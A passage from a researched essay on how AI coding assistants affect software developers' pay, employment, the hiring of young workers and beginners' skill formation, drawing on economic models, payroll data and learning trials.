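Suppose the developer in the dull $130,000 job produces work worth $200,000 a year to the employer, and AI raises that by 20%, or $40,000. If the job loses its $15,000 premium for tedium, the developer needs 37.5% of the gain to keep the same salary. With a smaller share, the salary falls, but a developer for whom avoiding the tedium is worth $15,000 is still better off. Whether developers get a share depends on how scarce they remain and on whether there is a gain to share. Chen and Stratton found that companies using coding agents produced more code without completing significantly more projects.

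### Wage data that could settle it

Average salaries by job title would not show whether employers pay more for dull work. Sullivan and To (2013), in *Job Dispersion and Compensating Wage Differentials*, note that much research finds weak support for the theory that workers are paid more for unpleasant conditions, and they attribute this to the method. Some workers are lucky enough to land jobs with both higher pay and better conditions, so good conditions appear to raise wages in the data. *Job Amenities and Earnings Inequality* identifies the same obstacle, which is that researchers seldom find workers who chose differently from similar sets of offers.

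Following the same workers from job to job helps, but Lavetti reports that doing so exposed other biases. The economist Charles Brown wrote in 1980 that the evidence contained "some clear support for the theory but an uncomfortable number of exceptions".

Stern's method would work better for programmers. Researchers would collect the job offers each developer receives at about the same time and ask the developer how dull each job would be, since people disagree about what is dull. The duller jobs among one person's offers should pay more. Researchers would then repeat the survey as AI spreads. The extra pay should shrink at employers whose tools have removed the dull work, and hold steady or grow at employers that ban the tools. METR's second trial gives some reason to expect the extra pay to last where tools are banned, because many developers passed up paid tasks rather than risk doing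 them without AI. The sample would need to be far larger than Stern's 66 people, because a pay difference of 2 to 5% is hard to detect when offers vary for other reasons.

A shrinking difference could still have another cause. AI might be lowering pay for dull jobs because it makes their skills common, not because it makes them pleasant. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare different kinds of work that AI has taken over:

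| Work that AI takes over | Effect on pay if it compensates for dullness | Effect on pay if it rewards scarce skill |
|---|---|---|
| Dull and easy to learn | Falls | Little change |
| Dull and hard to learn | Falls | Falls |
| Enjoyable and hard to learn | Rises | Falls |

The last row is the most useful. If AI takes the part of a job that people enjoyed and leaves them to check the results, employers that need the same number of people should have to pay more, because the job has become less pleasant. If salaries fall instead, scarcity matters more to pay than dullness. A company like SoftHouse would be a good place to test this, since all ten engineers whom Alami and colleagues interviewed there described a loss of meaning in their work. None of the studies described here has run this comparison.

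### Jobs that consist of dull tasks

The most drastic objection is that dull work is the reason the job exists. Graham came close to saying this about whole companies in *Schlep Blindness* (2012). A "schlep" is a tedious, unpleasant task, and Graham wrote that schleps are "pretty much what business consists of" and that a company is defined by the ones it is willing to take on. His example is Stripe, the payments company. For over a decade, thousands of programmers knew how painful it was to accept payments online, yet when they started companies they built recipe sites. Fixing payments was unattractive work, which kept competitors away.

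However, most of the work that put them off was outside programming. A payments company had to negotiate with banks, deal with fraud and comply with regulations, and AI assistants have changed this kind of dull work least. Cheaper code may even make a company's willingness to do this work more valuable, because competitors can copy its software more easily but still need their own agreements with banks.

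A column in Communications of the ACM suggests that programmers look hard at their daily work and ask whether they could write a program to replace themselves. Some will find that they could, because programming involves a lot of rote work. Dash thinks this threatens the larger, career-minded group, who mostly write standardised business code, and that learning another programming language or getting a new certificate will not protect them.

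Employers have replaced programmers with cheaper alternatives before. Salesforce, which rents out business programs over the internet, used to have the slogan "No Software." McKenzie reads it as a promise that customers could fire half the programmers working on their internal systems.

pragdave, in *It Still Takes a Programmer*, a blog post on AI, replies that typing code was never the job. Nurses take temperatures, but that doesn't define nursing, and programmers spend much of their effort helping clients understand their own problems and translating a messy world into something a computer can handle. The time records partly bear this out, since Microsoft's developers spent only about 11% of their week on new code in 2024. But the share of time is a poor guide to what the job is for. Meetings about a program, reviews of its code and repairs to it exist because the program does. If a company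 could get the program without the developer, it would not need the developer for the meetings either.

A developer's job depends on whether the company still needs that person to decide what to build and take responsibility for it. Some programming jobs never included much of either. When Yahoo bought Graham's start-up in the late 1990s, he found that Yahoo's programmers were there to turn product managers' ideas into code, which *Hackers and Painters* describes as the usual arrangement at big companies. Developers who only carry out other people's designs are most at risk from an agent that does the same. Those who also choose the design, talk to users and answer for failures would still have a job if an agent did the coding, although they may enjoy it less.

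Of the three objections, the shortage of interesting problems is the hardest to answer. It doesn't depend on how employers set wages or how good AI becomes, and developers as a group can't escape it by improving their skills. The objection that dull tasks are the job holds for people hired only to implement, but nobody in this debate has counted how many such jobs there are. Employers probably do pay extra for dull work, but for IT workers the measured part is a few per cent of salary. Developers have more reason to worry that AI will lower their pay by making their skills common than by making their work more pleasant.

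## Will fewer programmers be needed?

Suppose AI assistants doubled every developer's output. Employers could build twice as much software with the same staff, or the same software with half the staff. Their choice depends mainly on how much more software they and their customers want once it costs less to make. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. A 1% price cut raises sales by 0.5% if the elasticity is 0.5, and by 1.5% if it is 1.5.

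### Cheaper software, more jobs or fewer

Imagine that a unit of software, such as a small feature, takes a developer 10 hours, and that 5 of those hours are routine. AI cuts the routine part to 1 hour and leaves the rest alone, so the unit now takes 6 hours. If the price falls in proportion, to 60% of its old level, buyers want 0.6^(−e) times as many units, where e is the elasticity. Each unit needs 0.6 times as many hours as before, so total hours change by a factor of

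0.6 × 0.6^(−e) = 0.6^(1−e).

The table applies this to an industry that starts with 100 developers.

| Elasticity | Software produced | Hours of non-routine work | Developers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +29% | +29% | 77 |
| 1 | +67% | +67% | 100 |
| 1.5 | +115% | +115% | 129 |

Non-routine hours rise as fast as output because each unit still takes 5 of them. At every elasticity, a developer who keeps the job now spends five-sixths of the week on non-routine work, up from half. But when the elasticity is 0.5, total hours fall by 22.5%, so the work gets more interesting for fewer people. Supporters of the claim would be right about 77 developers and wrong about the other 23. (This assumes that the non-routine work is the interesting part, which is not true for everyone.)

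The example also assumes that buyers get the whole saving. If a software company keeps half of it as profit, or spends that half on servers and AI subscriptions, the price falls only to 80% of its old level. At an elasticity of 1.5, buyers then want 40% more software, and the industry needs 84 developers instead of 129. Keeping all 100 developers would require an elasticity of about 2.3. Companies that write software for their own use don't charge a price for it, but cost affects their demand in much the same way, because a cheaper project is more likely to be worth doing.

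Demand also takes time to respond. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, argue that elastic demand is more likely in the long run, once businesses have adapted and developed new products. The same fall in cost could therefore reduce the number of jobs for a few years and increase it later.

### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

In the elasticity example, one developer's hour is interchangeable with another's, but automation can also change who is qualified to do the job. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two American occupations that lost much of their routine work to computers.

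| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Computers took over the easier part of accounting clerks' work, recording transactions and reconciling bank statements. The remaining problems required training, so fewer people could do the job and those who could earned more. For inventory clerks, computers took over the harder part, computing prices and checking stock against specifications. The job then consisted mostly of counting, stocking and weighing, so more people could do it, and pay fell.

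Autor and Thompson's explanation is that a job is a bundle of tasks that one person has to perform, so anyone who cannot do the hardest remaining task cannot take the job. Removing an occupation's simpler tasks therefore tends to raise pay and reduce employment, while removing its expert tasks tends to lower pay and increase employment.

To test this on 303 occupations, they compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They rated a task as more expert if its description used rare words that belong to a particular field. When the average expertise of an occupation's tasks rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, its wages rose by about 1.8% and its employment fell by about 5%, compared with other occupations. Apart from expertise, occupations that gained tasks tended to grow, and those that lost tasks tended to shrink.

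In Autor and Thompson's model, the number of accounting clerks falls because fewer people qualify for the work, not because customers have all the accounting they want. The model assumes that demand for every occupation's work has an elasticity above 1. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that saturated demand could plausibly explain the decline instead. Both explanations imply the same fall in clerk jobs, but they differ on pay, since a simple drop in demand would not normally raise it.

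Programming includes both simple and expert tasks. Automating boilerplate, which is simple, should push developers towards the position of accounting clerks. But assistants now also do much of the work that takes years to learn, such as finding obscure faults and applying a detailed knowledge of a programming language. If developers are left only to describe features and click through the results to check that they work, they could end up like inventory clerks.

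### What happened after Fortran

People have predicted the end of routine programming before. In 1954, John Backus's team at IBM wrote that its planned language, Fortran, should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". Programmers would write something close to ordinary algebra, and a compiler would produce the machine instructions. Fortran did remove much of the coding of the time, but programmers then used new languages like Fortran to write larger programs, which they still had to code and debug.

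O'Reilly argues that this has happened repeatedly. Tools such as WordPress let people without programming skills build a website, but successful websites grew so complicated that companies hired separate specialists for the part users see and the part that runs on the server. Services such as Stripe reduced taking payments to a few lines of code, and online business grew as a result, creating more work for programmers. O'Reilly expects AI to do the same. If it makes programmers ten times as productive but there are twenty times as many opportunities to use them, companies will need twice as many programmers. In terms of the worked example, that is an elasticity of about 1.3. This conclusion depends on the figure of twenty, which is an assumption.

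In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026), an economist who studies how technology affects work, divided the inflation-adjusted value of American software output by the number of developers. Output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025. Total output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, so the number of developers rose too.

Output grew roughly twice as fast as productivity, which would imply an elasticity of about 2 if lower prices caused all the growth. But people also bought more software because they had smartphones, faster internet connections and higher incomes. If demand would have grown by 5% a year even at constant prices, the same figures imply an elasticity of only about 1, the point at which productivity gains neither create nor destroy jobs. The history shows that employment can grow alongside rapid productivity gains, but not how much of the growth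 came from lower prices.

Bessen also describes how such growth can end. In the nineteenth century, machines took over most of the labour of making cloth, yet textile employment grew for decades because people bought so much more of it. By the middle of the twentieth century, people already had plenty of clothes, so cheaper cloth no longer brought in many extra sales, and employment fell. Bessen thinks software could reach the same point if people stopped wanting new or better products, but sees no sign of it yet.

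Software jobs could also disappear if nobody needed people to make software. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for freelancers on online labour markets fell by 20% to 50% for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation. But Bessen expects companies to still need people to design and check software products, at least in the near future.

### Brooks's limit

The computer scientist Fred Brooks gave a different reason for expecting programmers to remain necessary. *No Silver Bullet* (1986) divides the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. Essential difficulty lies in working out exactly what a program should do and how its parts depend on each other. Accidental difficulty comes from the tools, such as an awkward language or a slow machine. Brooks argued that earlier inventions, including languages like Fortran, had already removed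 accidental difficulties. Removing the rest could make programmers ten times as productive only if those difficulties still took up more than nine-tenths of their effort.

The same arithmetic applies to the worked example, although routine work is not quite the same as accidental difficulty. Five of the 10 hours each unit takes are non-routine, so an assistant that did all the routine work instantly could at most double a developer's output. Even if buyers then wanted no more software, half the developers would still have jobs.

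This protection depends on AI not speeding up the non-routine half of the work, but it already has. If AI cuts the routine part to 1 hour and the non-routine part from 5 hours to 2, a unit takes 3 hours.

| Elasticity | Developers needed (from 100) | Hours of non-routine work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 | −27% |
| 1 | 100 | +33% |
| 1.5 | 183 | +143% |

Speeding up non-routine work increases the effect of demand on jobs. The industry hires many more people if demand is elastic, but loses almost half its developers if demand is inelastic. In the inelastic case, the total amount of interesting work also falls, whereas in the earlier version of the example it rose even when jobs were lost. The claim that AI will leave developers the interesting problems therefore becomes weaker as AI gets better at design, unless demand for software is elastic.

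### Jobs and vacancies since 2022

In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) treat software as a good place to look for AI's effect on jobs because AI is most advanced there. Bessen counts a record 2.5 million American software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Output per developer grew by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 3.9% before, though three years are too few to establish a new trend.

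Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, found less encouraging results. They used the government's monthly household survey to count workers in every occupation for which programming is an important skill, including web developers, database administrators and some scientists. Employment in this wider group grew by almost 5% a year from 2015 until ChatGPT's release, and by about 1% a year afterwards. In industries where at least a tenth of workers are coders, growth fell from about 6% a year to roughly zero.

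Both accounts can be true because they count different people. Bessen notes that employment under the older title "computer programmer" has been declining for decades, and some of the growth in software developers may come from people whose titles changed. The wider count avoids that problem, but it includes people such as physicists, who do much more than write code. Both counts were still growing in early 2026.

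Developer vacancies have recovered from a low point. *Dev jobs up 10% YoY while other jobs down 5.8%*, a forum post, cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that developer vacancies rose by 10% in the year to February 2026 while vacancies overall fell by 5.8%. *Software job openings surge this year, defying AI fears* (2026) cites the hiring-analytics firm TrueUp, which counted more than 67,000 open software engineering jobs at technology companies, the most in three years and about 30% more than at the start of 2026. Both sources are second-hand, and vacancies may overstate hiring, because AI makes advertisements easier to write and some employers may now post jobs they have little intention of filling. Still, coding agents spread fastest during 2025 and 2026, and vacancies should have fallen if employers were using them mainly to cut staff.

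### Fewer young workers

Employment totals can hide a change in who gets hired. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, at firms that were in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could help with, and tracks employment by age.

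Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the three least exposed groups. Employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. The occupations with large declines include software development and customer support.

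Older workers had no such gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using a smaller set of firms with records back to 2018. The table's middle column gives the difference in employment growth since November 2022, and the last column gives that difference after adjusting for each occupation's share of college graduates.

| Age | Difference in growth (percentage points) | After allowing for education |
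|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Only the two figures for the youngest group are statistically significantly different from zero, and the second only barely.

Employers mostly did this by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them. Young workers left or lost their jobs less often than before, whether or not AI could help with their work, and the rate fell at least as much in the jobs where AI could help most. So a developer who already had a job in 2022 was in a better position than a student who expected to get one in 2026.

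The type of AI use also seems to matter. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether people hand over a task or work on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in how far an occupation's AI use leaned towards handing tasks over. Where people mostly worked with the model, there was no such fall, and employment of workers over 40 rose slightly. This pattern is hard to explain without AI, but the classification covers only Anthropic's users and describes how they used AI at the time, not what their employers did.

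### How far the payroll data can be trusted

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and they report several results that weaken the case.

Allowing for education halves the estimate for the youngest workers, from about 18 points to 9. In the larger set of firms with records only back to 2021, the estimate falls from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 could be due to chance. If graduates had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimates are better. But if AI competes most directly with what people learn at university, allowing for education removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

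The gap between the most and least exposed groups of young workers is also larger in ADP's records than in national data. From 2022 to 2024, it was 13 points in ADP's records but only about 2 points, and possibly zero, in the American Community Survey, the government's large annual household survey. But the two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, the sectors that matter more for programmers. The gap there was 23 points in ADP's records and 21 in the survey. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration.

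ADP's customers also tend to be larger firms than average, so if young developers were moving to start-ups, the study would miss some of them. However, there is some evidence that start-ups built around AI employ fewer people, and more senior ones. The effects may also differ in other countries. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite Danish research that found effects of less than 1%, but their review dates from September 2025, when coding agents were still new.

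### Interest rates, over-hiring and AI

Developers mostly build things that earn money later, so employers hire fewer of them when borrowing becomes expensive. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, points to two papers that found hiring in occupations exposed to AI was falling after rates began to rise but before ChatGPT's release. It also notes that AI models could do little in 2022. Companies had hired heavily during the pandemic as well, and some of the later decline may have reversed that.

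The payroll data allow a rough estimate of how much of the decline was a reversal of the pandemic boom. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. By about November 2022, the first 13 points of that fall had cancelled out the boom. The other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level. If employers had only been correcting their over-hiring, the decline should have stopped in late 2022, but it continued for more than three years, during which interest rates levelled off and then fell.

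Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations that were equally sensitive to interest rates, and the gap for young workers hardly changed. But their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may be a poor measure of how the rate rises affected software companies.

Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if every industry had kept the same proportion of coders as it grew or shrank. High interest rates that made software companies shrink would reduce this figure too, so any further shortfall must come from something that affected coders in particular. Even with this adjustment, they found that coder employment grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly after ChatGPT's release than before. Over three years, that adds up to roughly 9% fewer coding jobs than the earlier trend would have produced.

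The adjustment accounts well for an industry-wide slump, but less well for causes that affect only developers. If companies hired too many developers in particular during the pandemic and later cut them, the method would not separate those cuts from the effect of AI. Another possible cause is a change in American tax law. From 2022, companies could no longer deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they spent the money, which made developers more expensive to employ.

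Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer the points about technology companies and tax by showing that the gap among young workers is nearly the same when they exclude computer occupations or technology firms. This is good evidence that something affected young office workers in general, but it does not show what happened to young developers, who faced the tax change and the end of the hiring boom as well as AI.

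The fall among young workers in the most exposed occupations was largest, at about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most, and smallest in the states where they use it least. But the states with the heaviest use may also be where technology companies did most of their over-hiring.

Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom probably explain much of the early slowdown in developer hiring, but less of what happened later. The wider economy does not explain the later period either, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put American unemployment at only 4.1% in October 2026. AI has probably caused part of the continuing gap for young workers, but nobody has yet measured how much.

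### Pay, and which clerk a programmer resembles

Pay has not clearly changed as it should if developers were becoming like accounting clerks (rising as jobs became scarcer) or inventory clerks (falling as more people entered). Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in inflation-adjusted base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI. In exposed occupations, pay grew slightly more slowly for people who stayed with the same employer, while starting pay grew slightly faster for new hires over 25. After ChatGPT's release, pay rose somewhat faster for software developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers, but that difference had narrowed by 2026.

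The records leave out bonuses and company shares, which make up a large part of many developers' earnings. Pay also changes slowly, because employers seldom cut salaries. O'Reilly cites Bessen's research on the textile mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, where wages stayed flat or low for most of the first 50 years of the Industrial Revolution. Mill owners kept much of the gain, and workers and managers took decades to learn how to use the machines well. Developers could likewise have plenty of work for years before their pay reflected what they produce.

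The employment figures are more informative. If AI had mainly removed the expert part of programming, employers should have been able to fill jobs with less experienced people, and young workers should have gained. Instead, employers hired fewer young workers and kept their experienced staff. This is closer to what happened to the accounting clerks. Assistants took over work that companies used to give to beginners, and the remaining work requires someone who can judge the result. Young developers' faster pay growth is also consistent with this, since companies that hire fewer beginners may hire only the best ones, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not confirm that explanation.

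This may not last for experienced developers. In Anthropic's records of Claude Code sessions, people from other occupations succeeded at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers. Payroll data would not show this competition, because an accountant who uses an agent to build a reporting tool is still counted as an accountant. For simple business software, the outcome would be the same as for inventory clerks. More people would make software, but the skill would pay less and few of them would call themselves programmers. Developers of large systems that many people depend on are less exposed, because someone has to understand the whole system when it fails.

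## Can beginners learn without the routine work?

Companies that use AI assistants still need people who can judge what the assistants produce. Most experienced developers learned to do this through years of simpler work, such as fixing small bugs, writing tests and building features that someone else had designed, and their employers paid them while they learned. Assistants now do much of that work. Today's experts could keep the interesting problems while too few beginners learn enough to replace them.

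### In defence of drudgery

*In Defense of Drudgery* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, objects to the promise that AI will replace the "middling coder" and free great coders for breakthroughs. It argues that automating the middling jobs, though seemingly efficient, would leave future star coders no way to become good, because they all start out as middling coders and nobody can identify them in advance.

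The author describes what people learn from the dull parts of research, not of programming. People who search the literature and check citations by hand find ideas they weren't looking for and learn to filter information and notice discrepancies. In systems analysis, the author's field, researchers repeated incorrect information for decades because they accepted what others had treated as settled.

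The bell curve adds little to the argument, since a profession made up only of stars would still have an average. The argument depends on the claim that middling work turns beginners into experts, which the author supports only from experience. But the author also learned to draw plans with pencil and eraser as a student engineer, and considers it progress that computer-aided design made that skill obsolete. So only some drudgery teaches people something useful.

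### Learning a new library with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested part of this claim in a randomised trial at Anthropic. They paid 52 programmers a flat $150 each to learn Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that helps Python programs do several things at once. None had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs. One printed a line every second while other functions ran, and the other fetched records and handled missing ones.

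Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's concepts.

The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The paper describes this as a 17% difference, or two grade points, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The assistant also didn't make people significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it.

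Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the assistant's users by how they had worked with it.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
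| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

These 24 people averaged about 51%, so the group without AI must have averaged about two-thirds. People who asked for explanations or concepts therefore learned about as much as people with no assistant, and only the two who scored 86% clearly did better. The groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, those who asked good questions may have been better programmers to begin with.

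Most of the 52 participants weren't beginners, since 29 had been programming for at least seven years and only four for three years or less. The trial therefore shows that working developers can learn less about an unfamiliar tool when AI helps them use it. It also lasted about an hour, whereas developers build their skills over years. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further, because the person does less of the work.

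### Trials with students

A later trial with real beginners supports the result. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) gave three introductory programming tasks to students at the University of New South Wales who were taking their first course or had recently finished it. Of the 55 students in the analysis, some could use ChatGPT and the rest could search the web without generative AI.

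| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Score on questions about the tasks, straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Score on the same questions 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code students considered their own | 45% | 81% |

Some questions covered details of the solutions, which students would remember less well if they hadn't written the code themselves. The gap in general programming knowledge may therefore be smaller than the gap in scores.

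Other trials found no harm or even a benefit. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners at coding camps around Toronto and Ottawa wrote code better and faster with an AI code generator and did no worse later without it.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it within 35 minutes. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test they then took without it, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Those who used AI as a tutor kept their gains, while those who had it write for them did not. But only about 9% of the AI users, perhaps seven students, had it write for them.

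The instructions may explain why these results differ. Contractor and Reyes told students that their task was to learn, and the students' performance affected their pay. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as possible for a flat fee. An assistant that can both explain the work and do it will probably help people learn if that is their goal, but people who only want to finish will probably learn less. Most paid programming is closer to the situation in Shen and Tamkin's study.

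The design of the assistant also matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Access to an ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised their practice scores by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. In another trial it reviews, 968 people improved a great deal at empathic conversation after practising it themselves while an AI judged and guided their attempts.

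Beginners may find it harder than experts to learn from AI. Contractor and Reyes cite research in which an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. If programmers are similar, experienced developers would learn more from AI than beginners, who have more to learn.

### Which routine work teaches something

The best evidence that beginners learn from routine work concerns fixing their own errors. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the median programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it, and the gap in quiz scores between the two groups was widest on questions about finding errors. A typical useful mistake was calling a function from the Trio library without the keyword that makes a program wait for it, so the function never ran. To fix this, people had to understand how the library worked. Many other errors were mistyped names,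 which people corrected quickly and probably learned little from.

Typing code seems to teach much less. Nine of the assistant's users retyped its code by hand. They took about as long as people without AI, but did no better on the quiz than the nine who pasted it. This suggests that beginners lose little when an assistant types boilerplate they already understand.

It is harder to judge whether beginners need to learn a language's syntax, its rules of spelling and punctuation, by hand, because Shen and Tamkin's trial can't show this. In one of their pilot studies, people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax, and only 60% finished in time. The researchers wanted to measure what people learned about Trio, so they added hints. They also left code-writing questions out of the quiz.

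None of these trials tested whether people learn from writing tests or documentation, setting up a development environment, or updating old code. Writing tests might teach a beginner how programs fail, and setting up an environment might teach what a program depends on. Copying the same test fifty times probably doesn't teach much after the first few copies.

Routine work may also have helped beginners in ways a quiz can't measure. Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six senior engineers and eight students or recent graduates in South Korea for *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* One senior recalled doing minor jobs exactly as told while learning more from tutorials. Colleagues came to trust this engineer and handed over harder work. The minor jobs were partly a way to show reliability, and a beginner whose jobs go to an agent needs another way to show it.

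Another senior said that experience means knowing how work should not be done. One of the students said they lacked that knowledge, having "only seen the good examples". These are recollections from people in the researchers' own networks, but they fit the trial evidence about errors.

### Skills that programmers no longer need

Programmers have stopped learning basic skills before. Few now write assembly language, the language of individual processor instructions, because compilers produce those instructions for them. Software has not become worse, and most programmers have been able to move on to larger problems sooner. Writing code by hand could become a specialist skill in the same way.

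The comparison works only if people can trust an assistant as they trust a compiler. Developers seldom read what a compiler produces, so they don't need to know how. They still have to judge code from agents, and some already use AI for work they lack the skill to do themselves, as Microsoft's developers reported in August 2026. In a conference talk, *The Ladder is Missing Rungs*, Allan (2026) describes a "supervision paradox" in which relying on AI hinders the growth of the people who will have to oversee it. But agents are improving quickly, and if developers could one day accept an agent's code without reading it, the ability to read code would matter as little to most of them as assembly language does now.

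Another hopeful reply is that beginners can meet design problems earlier. A student can now build a working product in the first year and learn why its structure causes trouble, instead of spending that year on small exercises. In the World Economic Forum's *Software developers are the vanguard of how AI is redefining work* (2026), one engineer credits AI with raising his JavaScript skills, by his own estimate, from junior to nearly senior level in two months. No trial described here compared beginners who started with design to those who started with routine work, and an experiment lasting an hour or a week would be too short to settle the question.

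### How junior developers see it

Junior and senior developers have different views of how much juniors are learning. According to Okoone's *Junior developers believe AI improves learning*, a survey in the second quarter of 2026 found that 85% of junior developers thought AI had improved their understanding of software development. Only 16% of senior developers believed that juniors fully understood the AI-written code they submitted. Both views could be right, because juniors can understand more than before and still not understand all the code they submit.

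Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), in *From Junior to Senior*, asked ten developers with at most a year's experience to find a realistic bug using a coding agent. On unfamiliar work, juniors often relied too much on the agent, though some avoided it out of caution. They reported feeling like impostors and little sense of accomplishment. They valued AI for basic questions but went to colleagues to understand the wider context.

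Juniors can also find it hard to refuse AI even when they think it hurts their learning. One of the Korean students did assignments without AI at first, but stopped because classmates using ChatGPT were getting nearly perfect scores. The student got equal grades in two related courses, but felt that the one with assignments AI could complete had mainly taught them to use ChatGPT.

*AI is changing what it means to be a software developer* (Hale, November 2026) reported that junior workers were scared for their long-term careers. The report was apparently based on a survey by the technology company Adaptavist of 1,000 developers in Britain, the United States, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. *Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that nearly half of the developers thought AI was making software development a less attractive career,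 and three in ten said it was already harming their progress. Their complaints included a lack of hands-on learning. These figures cover developers in general, so they don't show how many juniors feel this way.

The same survey suggests that many developers have little freedom to learn slowly. In it, 47% said their employers judged them on how much they used AI instead of on the quality of their work, and 37% feared losing their jobs if they didn't use it (Sugue, 2026, *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure*). Even so, 82% of IT professionals in a European survey by the job site DevITJobs still thought learning to code was worthwhile (Salivio, 2026, *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills*).

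### Who pays for the training

Routine work used to cover much of the cost of training a beginner. Suppose a company pays a junior developer $90,000 a year for three years of training. For the next three years, the developer is worth $40,000 a year more than their salary to whichever company employs them. There is an even chance that they move to another company right after training. The table shows what happens if AI takes over some of the junior's routine work.

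| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly value of the junior's work | $80,000 | $60,000 |
| Company's loss over three years of training | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Company's expected gain afterwards | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Gain to all employers together | $120,000 | $120,000 |

Before AI, the company profits from training the junior. With AI, it expects to lose $30,000 by training them, although employers as a group would still gain $30,000. Each company does better by hiring developers that others have trained, but if they all try this, there will eventually be too few trained developers to hire.

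One of the seniors Yu and Moon interviewed, a start-up founder, had let many junior engineers go in 2025 and saw "no impact whatsoever". The founder doubted that a junior could do anything better than a Claude subscription, but also wondered who would become the next senior and said nobody had a solution. Octopus Deploy, which sells software tools, forecasts in its *2026 AI Pulse Report* (2026) that junior hiring will freeze from 2025 to 2027 and senior developers will be in short supply from 2027 to 2030. The freeze fits the fall in young workers' employment in American payroll records, but the shortage is still a prediction.

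Some employers still train beginners. A senior at a large Korean company said that juniors there did much the same work and learned much the same things as before, with AI added. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes protect juniors, though they have only this one case. Adrian Harwood, head of research software engineering at the University of Manchester, never gives a junior a project alone. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline* that senior engineers there review juniors' pull requests and teach them to "police the tool". This takes senior engineers' time, which companies may be less willing to give than a university.

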